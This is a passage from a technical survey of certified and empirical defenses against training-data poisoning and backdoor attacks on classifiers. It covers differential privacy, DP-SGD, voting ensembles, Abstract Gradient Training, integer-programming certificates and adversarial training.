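Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data, the algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the noise the developer will draw. The attacker has a cost function $C(\theta)$ that is small when the model $\theta$ does what the attacker wants. (This $C$ is not the clipping norm.) The cost could be the model's loss on inputs the attacker has relabeled, or the squared distance from $\theta$ to a model the attacker prefers. Since training is random, the attacker tries to minimize the expected cost $J(D) = \mathbb{E}[C(M(D))]$.

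Suppose the cost is never negative and $\delta = 0$. An expected value of this kind equals the integral of the probability that the cost exceeds $a$, over all $a \ge 0$. Differential privacy limits each of those probabilities, so for a training set $D'$ that differs from $D$ in one example,

$$J(D) = \int_0^\infty \Pr[C(M(D)) > a]\,da \;\le\; \int_0^\infty e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[C(M(D')) > a]\,da = e^{\varepsilon}J(D').$$

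After $k$ changes, the attacker's expected cost is therefore at least $e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D)$. To cut it to a tenth, the attacker must change at least 24 examples at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and at least 5 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If the attacker wants to increase the model's loss instead, $k$ changes can multiply the expected loss by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, by the same argument.

When $\delta$ is above zero, the proof also needs an upper limit $\bar{C}$ on the cost, because the extra probability $\delta$ could otherwise fall on outcomes with an unlimited cost. The bound becomes

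$$J(\tilde{D}) \;\ge\; \max\left\{e^{-k\varepsilon}\left(J(D) + \frac{\bar{C}\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right) - \frac{\bar{C}\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},\; 0\right\},$$

where $\tilde{D}$ is the poisoned training set. This floor can reach zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and a starting cost of half the maximum, it does so after 21 changes. With $\delta = 0$, the floor never quite reaches zero, but after 21 changes it is only 0.003% of the starting cost, so in practice the difference hardly matters.

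Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners to see how close an attacker could get to the lower bound on expected cost. Their attack chose $k$ training examples to alter, then adjusted them by gradient descent to reduce that cost. They tested it on linear models made private by adding noise to either the training objective or the final weights. The most effective version accounted for the noise while adjusting the examples. To choose the $k$ examples, it first adjusted the whole training set and selected those that changed the most.

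On 317 artificial points with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, altering 10 points did little damage. In one test, where the attacker tried to make the model fit a different set of labels, the attacker's cost (lower is better for the attacker) was 0.49 with 10 altered points and 0.32 when all 317 could change. The attacks improved steadily as the number of altered points grew to 100, and again when $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5. On medical records of 310 patients, also with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attack made private models tend to classify a cluster of ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. The attacker altered up to 100 records in these experiments, and with that many changes differential privacy guarantees only that the cost stays at or above 0.005% of its starting value.

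The attacks never reached the lower bound, so differential privacy protected the models better than the theory guarantees. Ma and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the bound uses no property of the learner except its privacy, and a better attack might exist.

### A certified radius for one prediction

Differential privacy gives a lower bound on a poisoned model's performance, averaged over the models that training could produce, whereas a pointwise certificate covers a single prediction. To get a pointwise certificate, the developer trains many models on the same data, each with fresh noise, and takes a majority vote, as in bagging. One private model isn't enough because its random draw may happen to favor the attacker.

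Let $p_1$ be the probability that a newly trained model gives the winning answer, and $p_2$ the probability of the runner-up. With $\delta = 0$, the developer can bound the two answers separately. The winner keeps at least $e^{-k\varepsilon}p_1$ and the runner-up gets at most $e^{k\varepsilon}p_2$, so the prediction is safe if

$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

Alternatively, the developer can bound the probability of getting any answer other than the winner, which is at most $e^{k\varepsilon}(1-p_1)$ after the attack. If this stays below one half, the winner still has a majority, so the prediction is safe if

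$$k < \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_1)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, bounding each answer's share separately certifies 2 changes. For three changes, the lower bound on the winner's share is 0.20 and the upper bound on the runner-up's is 0.45, but the two shares can't reach these bounds at once. Bounding the combined share of all other answers certifies 3 changes, because that share can reach at most 0.45. With a fourth change, this bound rises to 0.74.

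The majority argument sometimes certifies a smaller radius than the separate bounds. If the winner has half the votes and the strongest rival has a tenth, the majority argument certifies nothing, while the separate bounds certify one change. The developer can compute both radii and use the larger one.

The next table shows the radius from the majority argument with $\delta = 0$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Winner has 90% | Winner has 99% | Winner has 99.9% |
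|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 39 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each tenfold reduction in the share of losing votes adds the same number of changes to the certified radius, so even a nearly unanimous vote doesn't help much. The developer also has to estimate the vote share by sampling. At the confidence level that Jia and colleagues used for bagging, 1,000 unanimous models show only that the winner's probability is at least 0.982, which gives a radius of 6 changes at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. For a 90% vote to withstand 500 changes, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.003.

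### Counting the poison in each batch

Much of this weakness comes from the group privacy argument, which repeats a worst-case step $k$ times and ignores how DP-SGD works. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) instead analyzes how the random batches and Gaussian noise affect a whole group of poisoned examples, and reports certificates more than twice as large as earlier ones.

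Saxena and colleagues found an error in the group analysis, which assumed that $r$ poisoned examples together could move the sum of clipped gradients by no more than one clipping norm. If all $r$ are in the same batch, they can move it by $r$ clipping norms, so the reported doubling needs recalculating. Their correction replaces the noise level $\sigma$ with $\sigma/r$. This makes the bound valid but very pessimistic, since it treats every batch with at least one poisoned example as if it contained all $r$.

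With 26 poisoned images and a sampling rate of 128/50,000, about 6% of batches contain at least one poisoned image, and a batch containing all 26 would practically never occur. Saxena and colleagues derive a better certificate by counting how many poisoned examples are likely to be in each batch. They compare two one-dimensional distributions, one for the examples the attacker removed and one for those the attacker inserted:

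$$P:\; m_- + \sigma Z, \qquad Q:\; -m_+ + \sigma Z.$$

Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $m_-$ counts how many of the $r_-$ removed examples would have been in the batch, and $m_+$ counts how many of the $r_+$ inserted examples are in it. Each example is in a batch with probability $\gamma$, so both counts follow binomial distributions. The more the two distributions being compared overlap, the harder it is to detect the attack from the outcome of one training step. A numerical privacy accountant then combines all the steps. The developer has to repeat the calculation for every split of the budget between removals and insertions, which means 27 cases for a budget of 26. Using a single worst case for all of them would be simpler but give a smaller radius.

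The calculation also uses the whole privacy profile $\delta(\varepsilon)$, meaning the smallest $\delta$ that works for each $\varepsilon$, where earlier methods used one pair of values or a looser summary. The profile is the largest hockey-stick divergence between the two outcomes, the same measure that gave Rose and Oprea their best certificates. For each case, the prediction is safe if

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) > 1.$$

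The left term is the winner's lowest possible probability under the attack, and the right term is the lowest possible probability of getting some answer other than the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner stays ahead. Because $\varepsilon$ can be negative here, this condition already covers the majority argument.

An approximation shows roughly how large the radius is. When $\sigma/\gamma$ is large, as it was in these experiments, Saxena and colleagues observe that a step of DP-SGD behaves much like adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\gamma$ and no sampling. For $T$ steps, the certificate then has the same form as RAB's:

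$$r\sqrt{T} \;<\; \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{z_1 - z_2}{2},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the values at which the standard normal distribution function equals $p_1$ and $p_2$. With $\sigma = 3$, eight passes over CIFAR-10 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is about 26 insertions or deletions, or 13 replaced images.

The same training run has an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.15 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. If the developer used only that pair and the group privacy bound, the radius would be 10. A pair with $\delta = 10^{-3}$ would nearly double the radius, although a privacy expert would consider such a large $\delta$ unacceptable. Only the radius matters for poisoning, so the developer can use the whole profile without any loss.

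Under the same approximation, training for 15 passes would reduce the radius from 26 to about 19 for the same vote, because it takes more steps. With ten times as much data and the same batch size and number of passes, the radius would grow by a factor of only about 3.2. DPA's radius would grow tenfold for the same vote shares, because the developer could use ten times as many shards.

Saxena and colleagues report higher certified accuracy for DP-SGD than Liu and colleagues' analysis gives. They also compare DP-SGD with DPA on 100 shards, where no certified radius can exceed 50. Equal vote shares favor DPA, so the comparison depends on the accuracy of the models. With 90 of 100 votes against 10, DPA would certify 39 or 40 insertions or deletions, depending on the tie-breaking rule, but each of its base models trains on only about 500 images, which makes such a large majority less likely.

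Each vote requires another training run, as with bagging. Saxena and colleagues list this as a limitation, though certification happens before deployment. The certificate covers inserted and deleted examples, which Rose and Oprea's framework does not.

### Covering the trigger as well

A backdoor attacker also changes the test input. Saxena and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the test image and treat the noise as one more step in the privacy calculation. The resulting certificate, like BagFlip's, guarantees that the poisoned models give the triggered image the same label that clean models give the original image.

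Their approach also works for DPA, without any noise in training. The developer thinks of each vote as picking one of $N$ shards at random and then adding noise to the test image. If the attacker makes up to $R$ insertions or deletions, at most a share $R/N$ of the shards differ, and the combined privacy profile is

$$\delta_c(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon),$$

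where $\delta_b$ is the profile of the noise on the test image. A poisoned shard counts as completely lost, and the noise protects the rest.

For example, with 100 shards, vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and test noise with standard deviation $s$, the certificate covers any trigger up to a size of $1.28s$ if the training data is clean. With ten poisoned insertions it covers triggers up to $1.08s$, and with 30 up to $0.50s$. With 40 it covers no trigger, because the poison alone could produce a tie. Since the certified trigger size shrinks as the number of insertions grows, a radius for the training data is of little use for judging robustness to a backdoor without the matching limit on the trigger. As with the other smoothing methods, the certificate does not cover large triggers.

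### Why clipping and noise help in practice

Researchers have also tested DP-SGD as an ordinary defense by training one model and attacking it. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) describes the resulting disagreement.

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong and colleagues (2020) examined the gradients during poisoned training. According to Razmi and colleagues, Hong's team found that the gradients of poisoned examples were longer than those of clean ones and pointed in different directions. In a backdoor attack, for example, a network that already recognizes stop signs makes a large error on a stop sign labeled "speed limit", and a large error usually produces a long gradient. If that gradient is 20 times as long as a typical clean one, the poisoned image has as much influence on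 the step as 20 clean images. Clipping removes this extra influence, and the noise helps to obscure the gradient direction that the poisoned images share.

This explanation doesn't depend on the privacy guarantee. If it is right, an attacker may be able to defeat the defense by making poisoned images with small gradients, or by using enough of them that their clipped gradients add up. Razmi and colleagues report that Hong and colleagues found some protection against particular attacks, but that their results against inserted backdoors were not promising.

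Jagielski and Oprea (2021) then objected, in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, that differential privacy itself can't serve as a defense against poisoning. According to Razmi and colleagues, Jagielski and Oprea argue that the robustness of DP-SGD may come from parameters other than the noise.

Razmi and colleagues attacked DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet to extract features and trained only a small classifier on top. The attacker pasted a 4-by-4-pixel patch in the corner of half the images in one class (2,500 images, or 5% of the training set) and relabeled them as another class. Without a defense, clean accuracy was 91.24% and the attack success rate was 98.1%.

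More noise lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy. This tradeoff depended on the optimizer: plain stochastic gradient descent lost slightly more accuracy than RMSProp, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, but resisted the backdoor much better.

The clipping norm also had a large effect, and not always in the expected direction. With a small learning rate and strong noise, attack success followed a different pattern at small clipping norms than in the other runs. Razmi and colleagues speculate that a model trained this way barely learns what ordinary images look like but still picks up the trigger, which is simple and identical in every poisoned image. They conclude that a developer who doesn't know the attack can't easily choose the best clipping norm.

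These results support Jagielski and Oprea's point that two models with the same privacy guarantee can differ a lot in how well they resist a backdoor, since the optimizer and the clipping norm can vary without changing $\varepsilon$. Razmi and colleagues suggest that differences in such settings explain why earlier studies disagreed about DP-SGD.

Razmi and colleagues repeated the attack with 10% of the class poisoned, or 500 images. For DP-SGD, the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time was 2. The group privacy bound for 500 examples at $\varepsilon = 2$ contains a factor of $e^{1000}$, and the bound would already be too weak to be useful for a handful of examples, so the guarantee can't be what stopped this attack. But the noise that produces the guarantee evidently helped, since attack success fell as the noise increased. The guarantee has to hold for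 the worst possible poison, and a patch in the corner of an image is a much weaker attack than that.

### Voting and noisy labels as alternatives

Razmi and colleagues ran the same attacks on three other private training methods. One of them, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), splits the private data among "teacher" models, much as DPA does. The teachers vote on labels for separate, public images, and a "student" model learns from those labels. Noise added to the vote counts provides the privacy. PATE discards any image on which too few teachers agree.

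In these experiments, 200 teachers each trained on about 200 images, and the student had up to 10,000 images, some with the trigger. At full attack strength, PATE with the threshold and no noise gave the best combination of accuracy and resistance, although it has no privacy guarantee without noise. Adding enough noise to stop the attack lowered accuracy sharply, and $\varepsilon$ was still 4 at a high noise level. The protection thus came from splitting the data and filtering out disputed images. Using more teachers lowered both attack success and accuracy, the same trade-off as in DPA.

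The other two methods protect only the labels. Label differential privacy limits how much the outcome can change when one training label changes, and needs less noise than full differential privacy. LP-2ST trains in two stages on randomly changed labels and uses the first-stage model to narrow the set of labels that can be randomly chosen in the second. ALIBI adds noise to the labels and repeatedly estimates the true ones during training. A backdoor relies on a consistent link between a trigger and a label, so noisy labels can weaken it. But the formal guarantee covers only label flips, and this attacker also changed the images.

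With the full attack, LP-2ST at $\varepsilon = 1$ reduced the attack success rate from 98.1% to 39%, but clean accuracy fell to 78%. The following table gives results for the weaker attack on 500 images, with each method set to keep the success rate at or below 1%.

| Method | Clean accuracy | $\varepsilon$ | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 88.67% | 2 | 140 s |
| PATE | 85.02% | No guarantee | 220 s |
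| ALIBI | 89.53% | 2 (labels only) | 59 s |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 (labels only) | 58 s |

DP-SGD and ALIBI stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by about two to three points. The $\varepsilon$ values of the label-only methods aren't comparable with that of DP-SGD, because they bound the effect of a different kind of change to the training data. The training times are short because only the small classifier on top of the fixed features was trained by gradient descent. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for every example, which would take much more computation in a large network trained from scratch.

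A stricter $\varepsilon$ than is needed to stop an attack can lower accuracy. With $\varepsilon$ fixed at 1, DP-SGD, ALIBI and LP-2ST reduced attack success to zero when up to 10% of the class was poisoned, but accuracy fell by about 10%. As the attacker poisoned more images, accuracy stayed about the same and attack success rose. A developer who doesn't know the size of the attack has to choose between giving up accuracy for protection that may not be needed and leaving the model open to a stronger attack.

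The tests cover a narrow range of conditions. Razmi and colleagues used one kind of trigger, fixed in advance, and left out data augmentation because it weakens the attacks. On CIFAR-10 they also kept the pretrained features fixed, which leaves fewer weights for the poison to change, although they found similar results on MNIST with a small network trained from scratch. An adaptive attacker who knew about the clipping could try to design poison with short gradients that resemble clean ones. Ma and colleagues designed attacks that took the defense into account, and these succeeded against private models once they could alter enough examples, but those models were linear.

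Clipping without noise provides no differential privacy, but it limits how far poison can directly move the weights in one step. With learning rate $\eta$, batch size $B$, clipping norm $C$ and $r$ inserted examples in the batch, that distance is at most $\eta r C/B$. This bound alone doesn't certify a whole training run, because the first poisoned step changes the weights, which changes the gradients of the clean examples. A proof has to track that effect through every later step.

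## Bounding every step of a training run

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) tracks that effect while the developer trains one ordinary model. At each step, it computes a lower and an upper limit on the value each weight could have if an attacker had poisoned the data. After the last step, the developer checks whether any weights within those limits would change a given prediction. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* introduced the method, and Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) extended it to deleted data and private predictions in *Abstract Gradient Training*.

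AGT needs no ensemble and no noise, so its certificate has no failure probability. The certificate applies to one training run with fixed initial weights, settings and order of examples, all of which the attacker may know.

### One step of the algorithm

Before training, each weight's lower and upper bounds both equal its initial value. Each step must then account for poison in the current batch and for the range of weights that poison in earlier batches could have produced.

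Take a single weight $\theta$ with limits $[\theta_L, \theta_U]$, and suppose the attacker can make limited changes to at most $n$ of the $b$ examples in a batch. For each example $i$, the developer computes two upper limits on its gradient. The first, $u_i$, holds for the unaltered example and any weights within the current limits. The second, $\tilde{u}_i$, also allows the worst permitted change to the example. The average gradient is then at most

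$$\Delta_U = \frac{1}{b}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{b} u_i + \text{the sum of the } n \text{ largest values of } (\tilde{u}_i - u_i)\right].$$

The lower limit $\Delta_L$ follows in the same way. With learning rate $\alpha$, the new limits are

$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha\Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha\Delta_L.$$

If the old limits contain every weight the attacker could have caused, so do the new ones. By induction, the final limits contain every weight that an allowed attack could cause.

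The developer gets the gradient limits for a neural network by running the usual forward and backward passes with intervals in place of numbers. Multiplying two matrices of intervals takes at most four times as much computation as multiplying ordinary ones. For the forward pass, the developer can also use a version of CROWN, a method that bounds a network's output with linear functions. CROWN tends to be tighter for deep networks and plain interval arithmetic for some shallow ones, so the experiments use the tighter limits from the two methods.

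The same interval arithmetic can certify predictions. If the lowest possible score of the winning class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed attack changes the prediction. To certify against backdoor attacks, the developer also replaces the test input with an interval that contains every version of it a permitted trigger could produce.

### Two steps with one weight

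In a simple example, a model predicts $\theta x$ and trains on the squared error $(\theta x - y)^2$. Every batch has ten examples with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and the attacker may change one label in each batch to any value between 0 and 2. The weight $\theta$ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1.

In the first step, each clean example has a gradient of $2(0 - 1) = -2$. The poisoned example's gradient can be anywhere from $-4$ to 0. The average gradient is therefore between $-2.2$ and $-1.8$, and the weight ends up between 0.18 and 0.22. Without poison it would be 0.20.

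In the second step, the clean gradients range from $-1.64$ to $-1.56$ because the weight is uncertain. The poisoned gradient can be as low as $2(0.18 - 2) = -3.64$ or as high as $2(0.22 - 0) = 0.44$. The average is between $-1.84$ and $-1.36$, so the new limits are

$$\theta_L = 0.18 + 0.136 = 0.316, \qquad \theta_U = 0.22 + 0.184 = 0.404.$$

Without poison, the weight would be 0.36. For a test input of $x = 3$, the prediction must lie between 0.948 and 1.212. If the model answers "yes" whenever its output is at least 0.9, the answer "yes" is certified.

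AGT's limits are wider than they need to be. The lowest weight an attacker can reach is 0.324, by setting the poisoned label to 0 in both steps, and the highest is 0.396, by setting it to 2. AGT's lower limit of 0.316 combines a weight of 0.18 with a gradient that is only possible at a weight of 0.22, and no single training run has both. If the cutoff were 0.96 instead of 0.9, no attack could change the answer at $x = 3$, since the output is at least 0.972, but AGT couldn't prove it.

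### Arbitrary examples and clipping

If the attacker can replace whole examples, the gradient of a poisoned example has no limit. In the one-weight model it is $2x(\theta x - y)$, which the attacker can make arbitrarily large by choosing a large $x$. The developer therefore has to change the training procedure to clip gradients. AGT limits each coordinate of every example's gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, which fits interval arithmetic better than limiting the length of the whole gradient, as DP-SGD does.

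With $u_i$ now an upper limit on the clipped gradient, the worst case for $n$ replaced examples is

$$\Delta_U = \frac{1}{b}\left[\text{the sum of the } b-n \text{ largest } u_i + n\kappa\right].$$

The attacker removes the $n$ examples with the smallest gradients and inserts $n$ with the largest gradient that clipping allows.

In the one-weight model with $\kappa = 5$ and one replaced example per batch, the weight lies between 0.13 and 0.23 after one step and between 0.219 and 0.437 after two. The second interval is about 2.5 times as wide as when the attacker could only move a label between 0 and 2. A smaller $\kappa$ would narrow it, but too small a $\kappa$ also clips the clean gradients and slows training.

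### What the budget counts

The budget $n$ is the number of poisoned examples in each batch, not in the whole dataset, which matters when comparing AGT with other certificates. A certificate for $n$ per batch also covers any $n$ poisoned examples in the dataset, since no batch can then contain more than $n$ of them. It covers $n+1$ in the dataset only if the attacker can't put them all in the same batch.

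For example, one experiment trains on 2,049,280 electricity records in batches of 10,000, with $n = 100$. In the worst case, the certificate covers only 100 altered records, or 0.005% of the data. It covers far more if the developer shuffles the records and the attacker doesn't know their order. With 10,000 poisoned records, a batch would contain about 49 on average and practically never more than 100. Sosnin and colleagues note that the certificate would then hold with high probability instead of certainty.

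The certificate also assumes that each poisoned example replaces a clean one in the training order, because an extra example at the start of the dataset would change almost every batch. A developer can drop the fixed-order assumption by taking the worst gradients from the whole dataset at each step instead of from one batch, but this loosens the limits.

### Attackers who react during training

In online learning, a developer keeps updating a model as new data arrives, for example from users. An attacker can watch how the model changes and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. AGT covers such an attacker because its limits account for any poison within the budget in every batch, whatever came before. However, the limits keep widening as training continues.

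In the one-weight model with one movable label per batch, the real effect of the poison levels off. Each update keeps 80% of the current weight and adds a contribution from the new batch, so the effect of old poison fades. No matter how the attacker adapts, the weight eventually stays between 0.9 and 1.1. AGT's interval instead grows by 20% at each step, plus the effect of the new poison. After 20 steps it is about 7.5 wide, while the true range is about 0.2 wide. A useful certificate for a model that never stops training would have to account for this fading.

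### Why the limits widen

Longer training makes the bounds looser because each step starts from the previous interval, which doesn't record which weights go with which gradients. AGT also chooses the worst $n$ examples separately for each weight. A real attacker has to choose one set of $n$ examples for all the weights, and the set that raises one weight the most usually isn't the worst for another.

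Larger models loosen the bounds further. A neuron sums many inputs, and interval arithmetic assumes that all their errors push the sum in the same direction. With 100 inputs that could each be off by 0.01, the sum could be off by 1, although an attacker could rarely arrange that. The next layer starts from these wider intervals, so the bounds tend to loosen exponentially with depth.

A flipped label widens the limits more than a slightly altered input does, because the label moves from 0 to 1 while the input may move by only 0.01. On a two-class dataset of points in the plane, with a network of 128 hidden neurons, five flipped labels per batch made the limits about as wide as 200 slightly altered inputs did. Tasks with more than two classes are harder because the interval for the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, is especially loose.

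Large batches strengthen the guarantees because they dilute the $n$ poisoned examples. Training for fewer passes over the data also helps. Sosnin and colleagues found that meaningful guarantees often required large batches, fewer passes, or both.

### Results on four tasks

| Task | Training examples | Batch size | Passes over the data | What AGT trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | 2,049,280 | 10,000 | 1 | Network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons |
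| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 60,000 | 3 | Classifier on 32 features computed from the pixels |
| Detecting disease in retinal scans | 97,477 | 6,000 | 2 | Final dense layers of a small pretrained image network |
| Predicting steering angles from road images | 31,573 | 10,000 | 2 | Dense layers of a pretrained network with four convolutional layers |

The MNIST model trained for only three steps, since each batch was the whole dataset. In the retinal and steering tasks, AGT's certificates covered only the fine-tuning of the last layers and held only if the pretraining data was clean.

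On the electricity data, AGT still gave useful limits on the prediction error when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 records in a batch, and therefore every record in the dataset. A wider or deeper network loosened the limits, as did a higher learning rate.

The MNIST test allowed only label flips. AGT certified more predictions than the label-noise method of Rosenfeld and colleagues when there were few flips, but DPA with 3,000 models was better at every budget. AGT's advantage was that it computed its limits in a few seconds and needed only one model.

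For the retinal scans, the researchers pretrained a network to tell healthy retinas from two diseases, then fine-tuned it on a third disease, drusen, whose examples might be poisoned. Each batch contained 3,000 drusen scans. With 600 of them mislabeled, the certified accuracy fell to the accuracy of the pretrained network, so the developer could no longer prove that fine-tuning had helped. If the attacker could alter the scans by at most 0.02 per pixel, this happened with about 500 poisoned scans per batch.

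The backdoor guarantee was weak. Even without poisoned training data, a test-time change of 0.009 per pixel reduced certified accuracy to below 50%, because the pretrained network was already vulnerable to small input changes.

Each AGT training step took 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as an ordinary one on three of the tasks, and nearly ten times as long on the retinal scans.

The researchers also compared the limits with simple attacks. On the electricity data, attacks designed to push particular weights as far as possible left them close to their clean values, while AGT's limits were much wider. On the retinal scans, random label flips lowered accuracy significantly, but accuracy stayed above the certified value. These attacks weren't optimal, so part of the gap may come from weak attacks rather than loose limits.

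### Deleted data and private predictions

A user may ask a company to delete their data, and retraining the model after each request is expensive. If the attacker can remove up to $n$ examples but not add or change any, AGT's limits contain every model the developer could have trained without the removed examples. A prediction certified for $n$ removals would therefore stay the same after retraining. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a system with certificates for all its queries could stay online until the number of deletion requests reaches $n$.

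Removal gives tighter limits than poisoning because the developer has already seen every gradient involved. The average is highest after removing the $n$ examples with the smallest gradients, and no unknown example replaces them.

AGT can also reduce the noise needed for private predictions. Some private systems add noise to each answer instead of to the training process, and the amount depends on how much one person's data could change the answer. Without other information, the developer has to assume that one person could flip a yes-or-no answer. If a certificate shows that the answer would stay the same after many changes to the data, the developer can safely add less noise.

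### Solving the whole run exactly

The developer can also describe the entire training run as one mixed-integer program, in which only some variables must be whole numbers, instead of passing intervals from step to step. A variable $s_i$ is 1 if the attacker altered example $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the $s_i$ sum to at most $n$. Each example has only one such variable, so $n$ limits the number of altered examples in the whole dataset, and an altered example stays the same in every pass. Other variables represent the weights and gradients at each step, linked by the training equations. The solver then looks for the largest and smallest value each final weight can take.

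Sosnin and colleagues tested this on 128 points in the plane. They trained a classifier with ten weights over 14 batches and allowed one label flip. The next table shows the total width of the limits on the ten weights, first when each batch is solved as a separate problem and then when all 14 are solved as one.

| Method | Width, one batch at a time | Time | Width, whole run at once | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
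| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 s | | |
| Linear approximation | 311.3 | 66 s | 207.7 | 157 s |
| Integer program with products approximated | 207.5 | 355 s | 16.6 | 9,020 s |
| Exact integer program | 198.5 | 290 s | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

The exact program for the whole run gave limits 22 times narrower than interval arithmetic but took about 1,500 times as long. Solving each batch exactly removed less than half of the excess width. Most of the excess therefore came from representing each weight by its own interval between batches.

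With one flip, the researchers could check the limits by retraining the classifier for each of the 128 possible flips, and every limit matched the result of a real flip. Retraining is also much simpler for a problem this small, but it soon becomes impractical as the number of flips grows, since exactly five flips would give about 265 million poisoned datasets.

Even exact limits on each weight leave the bounds on predictions slightly loose, because the extreme values of different weights come from different attacks, and the prediction step treats them as if they could occur together. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by putting the test predictions into the same program as the training run. The solver then finds the worst possible attack and proves that no other attack does more damage. The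 paper reports exact certification for small, linear models.

This is hard to scale because the program needs a yes-or-no variable for each neuron, for each example in a batch, at each step. A network with 100 hidden neurons trained for 100 steps on batches of 100 examples would need a million of these variables, and solving such programs is NP-hard. The method also requires a loss that integer programs can represent exactly, which rules out cross-entropy.

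### Networks of unlimited width

Another approach avoids following the training steps. As a neural network gets wider, each weight moves less during training, and in the limit of infinite width the trained network behaves like a simpler model whose prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the test input and the training examples. The similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel, depends on the network's architecture and the inputs but not on the labels. With a suitable loss, the model is a support vector machine, whose trained solution satisfies a fixed set of equations and inequalities. The developer can put these conditions directly into an integer program, without a copy of the weights for every step.

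Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, used this to certify graph neural networks against label flips. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's features and those of its neighbors. Because flips leave the kernel unchanged, the attacker's problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program. Solving it gives exact certificates for single nodes and for many nodes together. On every dataset and architecture they tested, robustness leveled off at intermediate attack budgets instead of falling steadily.

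If the attacker can change the inputs, the kernel changes too, and the developer has to bound that change. QPCert, the method in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), does this for small changes that may affect every labeled example. Its bounds were close to the results of actual attacks when the input changes were small, but looser when they were larger.

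Both certificates are proofs about the support vector machine, but only the one for label flips is exact. They hold for the network itself only at infinite width, as does the exact form of EnsembleCert. Sosnin and colleagues point out that the label-flip certificate may not be exact for a network of finite width, whose weights move during training in ways that the kernel leaves out. A developer who trains an ordinary graph network therefore gets an estimate of its robustness, not a proof. If they deploy the support vector machine instead, the certificate applies to the model they use.

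Attackers can also add or remove links between nodes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* handles this by partitioning, with no kernel and no limit on width. The sparsity mentioned earlier makes this difficult. On Cora-ML, a standard citation graph, splitting the labels into 281 parts leaves about four labeled nodes in each, fewer than the seven classes. Even with 80 parts, accuracy is close to 40%, compared with about 79% for one network trained on all the labels.

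Gosch, Chen and colleagues therefore let each base model create more training data. The model's labels spread to neighboring nodes through the links. A network then trains on this larger set and adds its most confident predictions as further labels. If the links are also split, each model predicts some of its missing links. The vote certificate stays valid because each model uses only its own labels and links, plus the node features, which the proof assumes are clean. In their tests, this gave stronger guarantees than earlier methods on several datasets and kept accuracy competitive.

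## Adversarial training and robust loss functions

The evidence for adversarial training and robust loss functions as poisoning defenses is mainly experimental. Known attacks succeed less often against networks trained this way, but these methods don't certify any prediction against poisoned examples chosen by an attacker. Some of the methods have theorems, but these concern average loss and assume either that the attacker makes only small changes to inputs or that labels are wrong at random. The methods let the developer train a single deep network on all the data instead of an ensemble.

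### Training on home-made poison

Ordinary adversarial training defends against manipulated test inputs. At each step, the developer looks for the small change to each training input that raises the loss most, and trains on the changed input with its correct label:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, replaced these inputs with poison. Their attacker wants the model to misclassify one target image and alters some training images slightly, leaving their labels correct. The developer doesn't know the target, so the training procedure practices on other images. For each batch, it does the following:

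1. Assign each image at random to a poison part, with probability $s$ (usually 0.75), or to a target part.
2. Choose a false label for the targets, namely the most common label in the poison part.
3. Alter the poison images slightly so that training on them would push the model toward the false label on the targets.
4. Recombine the two parts, keep all the original labels, and update the model.

Step 3 uses a published attack, usually gradient matching. Gradient matching alters the poison images until their gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would teach the model the false label. An attacker might run 250 rounds of changes on a substitute model. The developer runs only five, but each is more effective because it uses the actual model as it trains.

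Geiping and colleagues plotted the features of a defended network and found that it assigned poison images near the target to the target's class, whatever their training labels. The poison in effect acted as mislabeled images and did not move the target into the wrong class.

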